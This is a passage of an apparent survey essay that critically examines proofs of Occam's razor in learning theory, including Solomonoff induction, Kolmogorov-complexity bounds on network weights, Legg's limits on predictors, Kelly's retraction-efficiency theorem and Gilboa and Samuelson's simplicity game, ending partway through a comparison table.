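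Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge a refined family of such bounds, the PAC-Bayes compression bounds, but reply that these are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. That is true. However, guarantees of low error in the classical theory require a similar assumption, that the small class contains a good hypothesis. Single hypotheses and classes therefore seem less different in this respect than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest.

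Their objection is much stronger when the labels are noisy. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are random errors, a hypothesis that reproduces all of them has to encode where the errors are. This takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average, in any code fixed beforehand. With 50,000 examples, the hypothesis is at least about 23,000 bits long and the bound is about 40 points. More data doesn't help, because the hypothesis gets longer at the same rate. A network that fits the noisy labels exactly may be simpler than other networks that fit them, but it is not simple enough for this theorem to explain its success.

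Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to supply the missing step. One is to assume that the world is simple. The success of machine learning might be evidence for this assumption, but if we accept the assumption because of that success, it is a poor explanation of the success. Another is to suppose that people produce simple patterns when they collect and organize data, though this is less plausible for text from the internet, which researchers use mostly as they find it.

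The most modest option is to look for the right bias in each field separately. Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) argue that networks succeed on images because real images have particular statistical regularities that networks are good at finding. Such accounts can be tested, but they don't provide a general principle, and the bias they identify may not favor simplicity.

### Does a small weight norm mean a short program?

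Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, presents a theorem about individual looped networks, which run the same block of computation repeatedly and can output a string of bits. The theorem requires each weight to come from a fixed, finite set of values, as it does on real hardware. Without this condition, a single weight could store unlimited information in its digits, as the frequency of the sine curve can.

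Let N be the smallest number of non-zero weights in any such network that outputs a given string, and let K be the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Up to constants, N is at most K, and K is at most N log N. The proof converts programs into networks and back:

1. Take the shortest program for the string. A fixed network that can simulate any program can load this one through one extra weight per bit, so N is at most K plus a constant.
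2. Take the smallest network for the string and list its non-zero weights. With W of them, it takes about 3 log₂ W bits to say where each one is, plus a few bits for its value. For 1,000 weights, that is about 33,000 bits. Together with a fixed simulator, the list is a program for the string.

The number of non-zero weights is a proxy for the weight norm. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, it equals the sum of squares. The match is looser at other precisions. A non-zero 8-bit integer weight can add between 1 and 16,129 to the sum of squares, so the "equals" in the title holds only up to a large constant factor.

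Musat also concludes that weight decay gives networks a prior close to Solomonoff's. This conclusion seems to fail as stated. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the proposed prior makes a network half as probable for each additional non-zero weight. For each weight, −1 and 1 are then each half as probable as 0, so the weight is as likely to be non-zero as zero. A typical network with a million weights would have about half a million non-zero ones. If networks can be of any size, there are so many large ones that the probabilities can't sum to one. The main theorem is unaffected, since it concerns only the smallest network for each string.

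That theorem supports calling low-norm networks simple, because it ties their norm to the length of a program. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the next step, the inference from simplicity to accurate prediction, and a translation between two measures of simplicity can't justify that inference.

Musat derives a bound on true error from the weight norm by applying the earlier bound for code lengths, with the list of weights as the code. With 50,000 examples and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the bound guarantees (at 95% confidence) that training and true error differ by at most 10 points only if the network has fewer than about 70 non-zero weights. If a network fits noisy labels exactly, its list of weights has to grow with the data, as any other code would.

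Musat concedes that the theorem describes the smallest possible networks, not the ones training finds, and that it covers networks that output a single string, whereas an image classifier has to handle many inputs. The theorem also can't fully explain benign interpolation, because the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without weight decay still generalized well.

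## Solomonoff induction and attempts at a general proof

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method whose hypothesis class contains every computer program. This class has unlimited capacity, so the inductive bias has to come from the weights on the programs, and Solomonoff gave shorter programs more weight. The method's total error is finite in any environment that a computer program could generate. Some researchers think this result solves Hume's problem and proves Occam's razor.

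### Programs made of coin flips

Suppose a computer reads bits from fair coin flips and runs whatever program they encode. The computer is universal, meaning it can simulate any other computer if it is first given a suitable interpreter. Its programs form a prefix-free code, so it can detect where each one ends.

The coin produces a program p, of |p| bits, with probability 2^(−|p|). The universal prior of a string x, written m(x), is the probability that the computer prints x and stops. It is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output x. If x had one program of 10 bits, two of 12 bits and eight of 15 bits, m(x) would be 1/1,024 + 2/4,096 + 8/32,768, or about 0.0017. The 10-bit program would contribute 57% of that.

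Real strings have infinitely many programs, because anyone can pad a program with useless instructions. Leonid Levin's coding theorem shows that the longer programs add only a limited amount. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, then

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where the constant c depends on the computer but not on x.

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand one holds because m itself can be used to write a short program for x. A computer can estimate m(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. With some care, it can turn these estimates into a code, as with any other prior, in which x has a codeword of about log₂(1/m(x)) bits. The codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program for x, and the shortest program can be no longer than this one. So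 m(x) can't be far bigger than the shortest program's share, however many long programs x has.

So although a fair coin favors no sequence of bits, a string with a short program turns up exponentially more often than one without.

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence using a close relative of m(x). It keeps every program whose output so far matches the data, weights each by 2^(−|p|), and forecasts the next bit from their combined weights. If only two programs matched, an 8-bit program that output a 1 next and an 11-bit program that output a 0, the odds on a 1 would be eight to one. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents this as Occam's razor combined with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that is consistent with the data.

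### A finite budget of errors

We can measure a forecast by its log loss. If a learner gave probability q to the bit that occurred, the loss is log₂(1/q), which is 1 bit when q is 50% and 6.6 bits when q is 1%.

If a program of L bits generates the data, that program always matches, so the combined weight of the matching programs never falls below 2^(−L). The product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the bits that occurred is therefore at least 2^(−L), and the total loss is at most L bits. If a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence, the learner will give the correct next bit a probability of 50% or less at most 100 times, and 1% or less at most 15 times.

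Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a more general result. Any list of predictors can be combined by giving each a positive weight and forecasting with the weighted mixture. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits above that of a predictor with weight w, because the mixture assigns the data at least w times the probability that the predictor does. The environment can also be random. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner's forecasts converge to 70% with probability one.

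### Does the bound justify the razor?

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. The theorems suggest a short argument for Occam's razor:

1. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight.
2. Its total error is finite in every computable environment.
3. So a preference for shorter programs leads to accurate predictions.

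Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes anything to step 2. The error is finite because every computable environment has some positive weight, however small. If a 1-bit hypothesis is true, a learner that instead uses the earlier prior that peaks at 20 bits still has a finite total loss, at most about 40 bits.

He also cites a theorem that weakens the link with brevity. Suppose a program's bits come from a coin that lands 0 nine times in ten. A program of twenty 0s then has a 12% probability and a program of three 1s has a 0.1% probability, so the longer program gets more weight. Yet using this coin with every universal computer gives exactly the same set of universal predictors as using a fair coin.

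Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*, defends the razor with a different argument. He reports, and accepts, Sterkenburg's rejection of the argument above as implicitly circular. The circularity is easy to see from the theorem that any mixture does well if the data come from an environment it gave weight to. Solomonoff's mixture gives weight to computable environments, so it does well if the environment is computable. Likewise, a learner that considers only the three flipping rules does well if one of them is true.

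The key assumption is therefore computability, which is hard to check. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not bound by statisticians' computational limits.

Computability is at most a weak kind of simplicity. Every computable sequence has a finite program, but that program may be too long for any physical memory, and the error bound would then be useless. Fair coin flips are also a computable environment, where the learner's forecasts converge to 50%, which is no better than chance. The assumption that the environment is computable also allows the patternless universe of the no-free-lunch theorem.

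The bound is smaller when the true program is short, so Solomonoff induction does learn simple environments quickly. But the weights sum to at most one, so a learner can only lower its bound in some environments by raising it in others. Favoring short programs helps if the environments the learner meets tend to have short programs, which the argument was supposed to establish.

### Short in which language?

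Program length depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If an interpreter of c bits lets computer A run programs written for computer B, then any program for B runs on A with the interpreter's c bits added in front. So every string's complexity on A is at most c bits greater than its complexity on B. *Law without law* (2017) explains that theorists use such inequalities to justify choosing any universal computer as the reference.

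The weights depend on the absolute difference in length, so a 500-bit difference has the same effect on programs of ten million bits as on short ones.

| Difference in program length | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times |
| 10 bits | 1,024 times |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 times |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ times |
| 500 bits | about 10¹⁵⁰ times |

Suppose Copy's program is 20 bits shorter than Flip's on one computer and 20 bits longer on another. The invariance theorem holds for both computers, but after six rows of the truth table, a learner using the first favors Copy by a million to one, while a learner using the second favors Flip by the same odds.

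More data can repair this, but a 500-bit difference would take 500 observations that are each twice as probable under the true rule.

Sterkenburg points out that, for any two fixed computers, the difference in a sequence's complexity per bit shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two computers on which its complexities differ by as much as we like.

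For example, someone could build a computer that prints one particular million-bit string if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal computer. The new computer is still universal, and the shortest program for any other string is at most one bit longer than on the ordinary computer. But the chosen string has a probability of at least one half.

That computer looks rigged, and Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to define what is wrong with it. He proposed that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. To measure this, he imagined feeding random bits to one universal computer until it starts imitating another, then feeding random bits to that one, and so on, while recording how often each computer turns up. If the frequencies settled into a stable distribution, they would rank all computers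 by naturalness. Averaging over the computers, weighted by these frequencies, would then give each string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of computer.

Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. Restricting the set might remove part of the dependence on which computer is used, but someone would have to choose which ones to include.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, and considers excluding rigged computers another way, by requiring that a computer and some reference computer have short interpreters for each other. But the same problem then arises in choosing the reference computer.

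### Counting the complex models

Leuenberger thinks he can prove the razor without giving short programs an advantage at the start. He rejects the most direct argument, that fair coin flips are impartial and a preference for simplicity follows from them by the coding theorem. A 10-bit program has a probability of 1/1,024 because one in 1,024 long runs of flips begins with it. But the computer never reads the flips after the program ends, so counting all those runs may unfairly favor short programs.

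His own proof gives equal weight to programs that all have the same large length. He calls this a democracy of models. For a model that fits the data exactly, it goes as follows:

1. Let o be the data so far, and let a and b be two rival predictions. A model that predicts a is a program that prints o, then a, and stops.
2. Choose a length of n bits, much longer than the shortest models. Every n-bit program that fits the data gets one vote.
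3. Count the votes for a. One way to build an n-bit program that prints oa is to take the shortest program for oa, add a description of the number n and a short fixed routine, and fill the remaining space with arbitrary bits. The routine makes the computer read the filler and ignore it. Since the filler can be anything, there are at least 2^(n − K(oa) − K(n) − c) such programs.
4. Show that there can't be many more. By the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, describing two things together takes as many bits as describing the first, plus the bits needed to describe the second once the first is known, up to a constant. Any n-bit program that prints oa reveals both n and oa. Once those are known, only about n − K(oa) − K(n) bits are left to specify the program, and there are only so many descriptions of that length.
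5. Divide the votes for a by the votes for b. The terms with n cancel, which leaves 2^(K(ob) − K(oa)), up to a constant factor.

Suppose the programs are 1,000 bits long, describing that number takes 15 bits, and we ignore the constants.

| | Prediction a | Prediction b |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 100 bits | 130 bits |
| Description of n | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| Room for filler | 885 bits | 855 bits |
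| Votes | 2⁸⁸⁵ | 2⁸⁵⁵ |

Prediction a wins by 2³⁰ to one, or about a billion to one. Leuenberger extends the result to models that use random numbers by treating the random bits as part of the program. He also requires that n contain no information about a or b, because otherwise someone could choose a length that favors one of them.

The mathematics seems sound, and Leuenberger credits earlier versions to a standard textbook and to Hutter. The problem is that padded copies of the same program count as separate votes. In step 3, all the votes come from the shortest program for oa with different filler. By step 4, these copies make up at least some fixed fraction of all the votes for a, however large n is. So the simplest model gets its majority partly because it is counted 2⁸⁸⁵ times.

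This is close to Leuenberger's objection to the coin flips, except that the computer now reads the redundant bits and ignores them, instead of never reading them. He could reply that no general method can recognize all the programs that do the same thing, so the duplicates can't all be removed. But that doesn't explain why an extra copy of a model should make its prediction more probable.

Leuenberger expects the theorem's constants to be in the hundreds of bits, so the theorem alone can't decide between two predictions whose complexities differ by 30 bits. He argues that the unknown deviation should have the same probability distribution for both predictions, and therefore cancels.

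Leuenberger considers a possible counterexample in which each deviation is equally likely to be +100 or −100 bits. In a quarter of cases the deviations would favor b by 200 bits, which would outweigh a's lead of 30 bits. He answers that b would still be improbable, because a and b are not the only possible predictions. This reply works when there are many possible predictions, but a missing row of the truth table can only be 0 or 1, so b would have a probability of about a quarter instead of one in a billion.

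If Leuenberger's proof succeeds, it shows only that when we choose between two particular predictions, the one with the simpler model is more likely to be right. It does not show that the world is simple. Leuenberger accepts that the laws of physics may be complicated, since a huge number of complex possibilities can have a large combined probability even if each one is improbable.

### Leuenberger's assumptions

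Leuenberger says that anyone who accepts five assumptions should accept his conclusion:

1. Scientific models have to be reproducible, so anyone must be able to follow their instructions.
2. A computer can carry out any such instructions. (This is the Church–Turing thesis.)
3. There are no other restrictions on what counts as a model.
4. By common sense, the untyped lambda calculus is extremely simple.
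5. Science should be impartial.

The first three define the set of models, and few computer scientists would object to them. The preference for simplicity has to come from the last two.

Impartiality can't settle whether to give equal weight to programs or to target functions. Leuenberger uses it to justify giving equal weight to all programs of the same length. But Wolpert was also impartial when he gave equal weight to every target function, and he found that no learner beats chance under that weighting. Copy and Flip tie under Wolpert's weighting, while under Leuenberger's the one with the shorter program wins.

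Because the vote is weighted by program length, the result also depends on the programming language. In a language where Flip has the shorter program, the same proof shows that Flip should win.

Leuenberger therefore needs the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Its only kind of computing step replaces a function's variable with the function's input. He describes this as cutting and pasting that a child could learn, yet the language can express any program.

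Choosing a simple language to justify simplicity looks circular, and Leuenberger answers two versions of this objection. One is that we can't identify the simplest language without already having a measure of simplicity. He replies that common sense is enough, because any formal measure would have to agree with common sense to count as a measure of simplicity. This works for extreme cases, since we can see without a theorem that the lambda calculus is simpler than a modern processor with billions of logic gates, or that the computer with a million-bit string built into it is rigged.

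But common sense can't judge simplicity to within 20 bits. There are other very small universal languages, and the length of a lambda calculus program in bits depends on how it is encoded. Leuenberger recommends John Tromp's binary version, which Tromp designed for this purpose, but concedes that it is not quite as simple as the original. He also argues that a small interpreter can translate between simple languages. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the probabilities based on two reasonable languages can still differ by a factor of 10³⁰.

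The other objection is that preferring a simple language already uses Occam's razor. Leuenberger answers that he wants a simple language for reliability. A language with a large library of routines could give a complex model a short program, whose length would not reflect the model's "true complexity". This assumes that models have a true complexity and that program length in a bare language measures it. Someone whose language has a built-in word for Flip could equally say that the lambda calculus exaggerates Flip's complexity.

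Even if the lambda calculus measures complexity fairly, it doesn't follow that rules with short programs in that language are the ones that predict correctly. To show that they are, we have to return to the vote and its padded copies.

Leuenberger also uses Müller's result, which he takes to show that averaging over many complicated languages cannot replace choosing a simple one. It rules out one alternative but gives no positive reason to trust the lambda calculus.

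His defense works best when the differences are large. If one model takes 10,000 more bits than another in one language, it will also be longer in any language that can be translated to and from the first with a few hundred bits. This is a good answer to the complaint that complexity is entirely subjective, but it doesn't prove that the simpler model is more likely to be right.

### A sequence for every predictor to fail on

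No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Finding the exact weights requires identifying which programs will eventually print a matching output, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever do so.

Computable predictors have a different problem, because for each one there is a computable sequence in which it predicts every bit wrongly. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and outputting the opposite of the bit it predicts.

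| Predictor | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 … |
| Repeat the last bit (starting with 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … |
| Repeat the bit before last (starting with 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 … |

All three sequences are easy for some other predictor. If a predictor gives probabilities, the next bit in the sequence is whichever one the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either one if the probabilities are equal. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit.

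Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic. As Sterkenburg states the result, no predictor can both be computable and learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction is exempt from the argument only because it isn't computable, so no program can work out the opposite of its forecasts.

Levin tried to soften this by using probabilities that a computer can approximate with estimates that only rise towards the correct value. Solomonoff's mixture has this property, but its forecasts do not, because each forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities. A computer can produce estimates that converge on the right forecast, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

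Supporters therefore treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that real systems should approximate, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. The diagonal argument shows that every such approximation fails to learn some computable sequence.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines the problem of uncomputability with the problem of language. Supporters say the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, because all versions of the ideal converge on the truth. They also say its uncomputability doesn't matter, because we can approximate it. They can't use both replies, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior.

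Saying that every capable AI approximates Solomonoff induction would also mean little because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and time limit. That includes a method that always bets on Flip.

### How complex must a good predictor be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) uses the diagonal argument to prove a result about every powerful predictor. He allows them unlimited data, time and memory, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors.

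Very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. The one that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random bits, as long as only 0s follow. But no simple predictor can learn *all* sequences up to a high level of complexity:

1. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor needs only the predictor's own program and a short instruction to output the opposite. So that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
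2. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity of more than n.
3. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be about n or more.

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. Legg also proves that such predictors exist and need not be much longer.

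A useful AI could still be small, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely hard to compute. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. That should cover any sequence a person will meet in practice, although the predictor would take far too long to run.

Legg's other main theorem shows that when n is large enough, a given proof system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for some predictor, and then prints that predictor. The program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But the predictor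 it prints must have a complexity of about n or more, and a short program can't print anything that complex. The search therefore never succeeds, which means there is no such proof to find. For reasonable choices of language and proof system, Legg puts the limit on n "in the order of 1000".

Both theorems concern the complexity of the predictor's own program, not whether it prefers simple hypotheses. Legg's construction of a powerful predictor illustrates the difference. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough output, then forecasts with one that matches the data. If the matching programs disagree, it uses the one that comes first in a fixed order.

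With enough data, all the programs that still match it will make the same predictions, so their order stops mattering. The predictor could always choose the longest matching program and still learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It ignores programs longer than n bits, but that cutoff comes from Legg's test, which includes only sequences with programs up to that length.

The unprovability theorem applies to claims that a particular predictor is powerful, so it doesn't rule out proofs about all powerful predictors, and Legg's own complexity theorem is one. But it's impossible to prove that all powerful predictors prefer simplicity, because the predictor that chooses the longest program is a counterexample. However, Legg's test ignores how many errors a predictor makes before it succeeds, and always choosing the longest program could lead to a great many.

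## Arguments that preferring simplicity pays even if the world is not simple

The philosopher Kevin Kelly counts the wrong turns a learner takes before it reaches the truth; Legg's test ignores them. He argues that minimizing these wrong turns requires Occam's razor, whether or not the truth is simple. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson use a prediction game to defend a preference for simplicity, but their proof supports a weaker claim.

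### Counting particles

*Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005) describes a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when the last one will come. An inquirer has to say what the total will be.

The particles stand for what Kelly calls effects, which may take arbitrarily long to appear but can't be undone once they do. For example, when a scientist fits a curve to increasingly precise measurements, data that rule out every straight line are an effect. If the curve bends only very slightly, that effect could take years to appear.

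The Ockham method reports the number of particles seen so far. A rival might guess 1 before any have appeared. Both methods converge, meaning that they eventually settle on the true total, whatever it is. To guarantee this, the rival must at some point abandon its guess if no particle appears, because the true total may be 0.

Suppose the machine will emit two particles. The Ockham method says 0, then 1, then 2, so it makes two retractions (a retraction is the withdrawal of an answer already given). The rival's worst case has three:

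1. No particle appears for so long that the rival retracts 1 and says 0.
2. The first particle then appears, and the rival has to go back to 1.
3. After it has settled on 1, the second particle appears, and it has to change to 2.

| What the machine emits | Ockham method's answers | Retractions | Rival's answers | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| One particle, early | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
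| One particle, late | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Two particles, early | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Two particles, both late | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |

The rival does better when particles come early, but its worst case has one more retraction for every total number of particles. If it kept guessing one more particle than it had seen, its answers could run 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, which is five retractions for two particles.

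### What the theorem makes necessary

Kelly (2007) proves a general version in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*. The theorem concerns two rules. The first, the razor, is to give only the simplest answer compatible with the data, although saying "don't know yet" is always allowed. The second, which he calls stalwartness, is to keep that answer for as long as it remains the simplest.

Kelly sorts the possible worlds by how many effects are still to come, and at each level compares methods by their worst cases for the number of retractions, how late they happen and the number of false answers. Among methods that converge, the ones that follow both rules are exactly the efficient ones, meaning that no other method has a better worst case at any level. If a method breaks either rule, some other method has a better worst case at every level.

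He has to compare methods level by level because the number of particles has no upper limit, which makes every method's overall worst case infinite. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* compares this to how computer scientists measure a program's worst running time separately for each length of input. The paper also extends the theorem to methods that choose answers at random. In rock-paper-scissors, random play has a better worst-case average than any fixed plan, but randomness has no advantage here, because flipping a coin to decide between the simplest answer and "don't know yet" only adds retractions.

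This is a necessity theorem, unlike most of the results in earlier sections. It shows that a method must use the razor to have the fewest retractions in the worst case. A method can still reach the truth without the razor, since one that answered "a million particles" until its thousandth observation, and only then started counting, would also reach it.

The razor also doesn't make the current answer likely to be right. If the machine is going to emit ten particles one at a time, the Ockham method's first ten answers are all wrong. Kelly gives a statistical example in which a scoring rule that penalizes extra parameters is used to decide which of two averages differ from zero. The true values are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, the rule starts to favor the answer that both are zero. It switches to one nonzero average at around 30,000 observations and to two only after millions.

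### Why the worst case?

An inquirer might care more about the average number of retractions than about the worst case. Suppose the question is only whether any particle will ever appear. An inquirer who follows the Ockham method answers no until one appears. One who follows a rival method starts with yes, switches to no if none has appeared by some deadline, and switches back if one appears later. The last two columns of the table show the average number of retractions under two different priors.

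| | No particle | Particle before deadline | Particle after deadline | Average if the chances are 60%, 30%, 10% | Average if the chances are 30%, 60%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ockham method | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kelly makes this calculation himself and accepts the result. The Ockham method has the lower average against every such rival, whatever the deadline, only if "no particle" has a prior probability of at least one half. That assumption would itself be a bias towards the simple answer. An agent that has good reason to expect a particle and wants to minimize its expected retractions should therefore violate the razor.

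Kelly replies that an average, unlike a worst case, requires a prior. He thinks no stronger guarantee is available without one, because some effects may be too subtle for anyone to detect yet.

In the LessWrong discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, one commenter objects that the rules of the game and the assumption that nature is maximally adversarial seem designed to make this version of the razor optimal. Another replies that Kelly wants to know in what sense the razor works, and that his answer is worst-case efficiency. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but it gives someone whose environment isn't adversarial no reason to use the razor.

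In *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi says Kelly's argument is nearly the only defense of the razor he knows that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. He discloses that Kelly is a friend.

### Why count retractions?

Changing one's mind can be a sign of progress, and critics have called the number of retractions a practical matter that has nothing to do with truth. Kelly agrees that science can't avoid retractions, but says this excuses only the unavoidable ones. He adds that scientists strongly disapprove of retracted papers.

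He also has a more formal argument. Everyone agrees that it matters whether a claim can be verified. Being able to verify a claim means being able to reach the truth with at most one change of mind, by saying "no" until the proof arrives and then "yes". So being one retraction away from a valuable state is itself valuable, and the same reasoning applies to two retractions, three and so on. This argument may show that each retraction matters, but it doesn't show how much. A forecaster who loses nothing by revising a forecast could reasonably not care how many retractions they make.

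The most serious criticism is that the theorem gives no reason to trust the theory one currently holds. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, considers two theories of aerodynamics that fit all the data so far. One is the accepted theory, and the other predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If our only reason to prefer the accepted theory is that choosing simpler theories reduces retractions in the long run, we have no reason to believe that tomorrow's flights will be safe.

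Fitzpatrick expects Kelly to reply that nobody has ever justified confidence in predictions about unobserved events, so we should settle for efficiency. Fitzpatrick answers that efficiency isn't enough, because prediction is too central to science. His criticism doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem then gives no reason why a machine that has to act soon should rely on the theory that is simplest now.

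Fitzpatrick also doubts that scientists can often guarantee convergence. If two theories agree on all possible observations, no method is guaranteed to find the true one, and Kelly accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such cases.

### Simple relative to a question

Kelly measures an answer's complexity by how many retractions the data could force on any convergent method before the method settles on that answer. This measure doesn't depend on a reference language.

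Fitzpatrick illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call emeralds "grue(2050)" if those first examined before 2050 are green and those first examined later are blue. Suppose we know only that emeralds are either all green or all grue for some date. A method that says "green" until a blue emerald turns up retracts at most once. A method that starts with grue(2050) may have to retract twice, switching to "green" in 2051 and then to grue(2060) when the first blue emerald appears in 2060. The number of retractions would be the same in a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" needs a long definition.

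This answers an objection to Solomonoff induction, but it makes simplicity depend on the question. Suppose emeralds could turn up in any sequence of colors, and we ask only whether they are all grue(2050). Then "yes" is the simplest answer until a counterexample appears, because one counterexample would settle the question, while no finite number of favorable cases could.

Kelly considers this an advantage, since statisticians also treat a precise hypothesis as the default when they test it. But it means a law of any length can be the simplest answer to some question. So his razor is not a preference for short descriptions, and he says his argument does not support using it to identify arbitrary computable functions, which is close to the problem Solomonoff wanted to solve.

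### Fate, Evolution and a bus timetable

In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) start with two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who check whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods. They record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that it ran. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits, that the bus runs every second period. Lisa has no preference among fitting theories and happens to pick "the binary digits of 43/128". These also begin 010101 but continue 100000, so Lisa expects a bus in the next period and none in the five after that.

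In the formal model, an agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in each period and scores a point if it is right. Before the game starts, two other players make one choice each:

- Fate picks the process that generates the data. The process doesn't react to the agent's predictions.
- Evolution picks the agent's rule for choosing theories, with the aim of maximizing the agent's average score in the long run.

Sally uses the simplest theory that fits the data perfectly. Lisa treats all perfectly fitting theories alike, so when some predict 0 and others predict 1, she is equally likely to predict either. The basic theorem assumes that the process has no randomness and is on the list of theories the agent can consider. The list may be infinite, but every finite run of data must fit some theory on it.

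Under these conditions, Sally's long-run score is 100% and Lisa's is 50%. If the true theory is the thousandth on Sally's list, she makes at most 999 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates the theory she was using. Lisa always has fitting theories on both sides of the next prediction, so she is in effect flipping a coin. Even if she picks the true theory, she soon drops it for another that fits equally well.

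More computing power wouldn't solve Lisa's problem. Gilboa and Samuelson point out that an agent who can think of every theory that fits the data but can't choose among them predicts no better than one who can't think of any.

### Does the list have to put simple theories first?

The proof requires only that finitely many theories come before any given one. Gilboa and Samuelson say that any such ranking beats Lisa's rule, whether it is based on simplicity, plausibility, aesthetics or a Bayesian prior. Sally could put the digits of 43/128 at the top of her list and still score 100% in the long run.

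Gilboa and Samuelson published a later version as *Subjectivity in inductive inference* (2012). In its abstract, they no longer mention simplicity and instead claim that agents who use no subjective considerations are doomed to overfit. This describes the theorem more accurately, because the theorem supports the claim that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that the bias has to be for simplicity.

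A learner can succeed even without a fixed ranking of theories. The 2009 paper also describes an agent that keeps its theory until the data refute it, then picks another at random from those that fit. If each pick follows one fixed prior that gives every theory a positive probability, the agent will eventually pick the true theory and never drop it. This agent still has a bias, because by the counting argument a prior over infinitely many theories must favor some of them.

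### When the preference stops paying

The advantage of Sally's rule depends on several conditions:

- **The process is on her list.** If it isn't, Fate could pick one that anticipates her predictions and does the opposite, which Gilboa and Samuelson call a simplicity trap. Sally can protect herself by flipping coins whenever her average score falls slightly below 50%. With this safety net, she never does worse than Lisa in the long run.
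- **She can carry out the rule.** If her rule is computable, some computable process will hold her to 50% or less, by the same diagonal argument that defeats other computable predictors. She can still reach 100% if the process never needs more than some fixed number of computing steps per prediction. Her ranking then has to take computing time into account as well as simplicity.
- **She is patient.** If the true theory is the millionth on her list, she could make 999,999 mistakes first. An agent that cares mostly about its early scores may gain nothing from the rule.

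Noise brings back the problem of overfitting. Suppose the process randomly produces a 1 in 90% of periods, so the best possible score is 90%. If Sally insists on a perfect fit, she will soon reject the true theory, "usually 1", and keep switching to theories that happen to fit the data so far. She needs to accept a slightly worse fit for a simpler theory.

Even that may not be enough. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a group of simple theories that take turns failing. Each predicts 0 whenever it is the one Sally would use and 1 otherwise, so it rebuilds its record while she is using another. Her score falls to 10%, far worse than coin flipping. She can avoid this by favoring theories that have consistently fitted well and using simplicity to choose among them. Her score then approaches 90% as she requires a longer record and a fit closer to the true theory's. But she still needs simplicity,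 or some other ranking, because there is always a theory that would have fitted every observation from the start.

### Two goals, two kinds of simplicity

| | Kelly | Gilboa and Samuelson |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the true answer, with the option of saying "don't know yet" | Predict 0 or 1 in every period |
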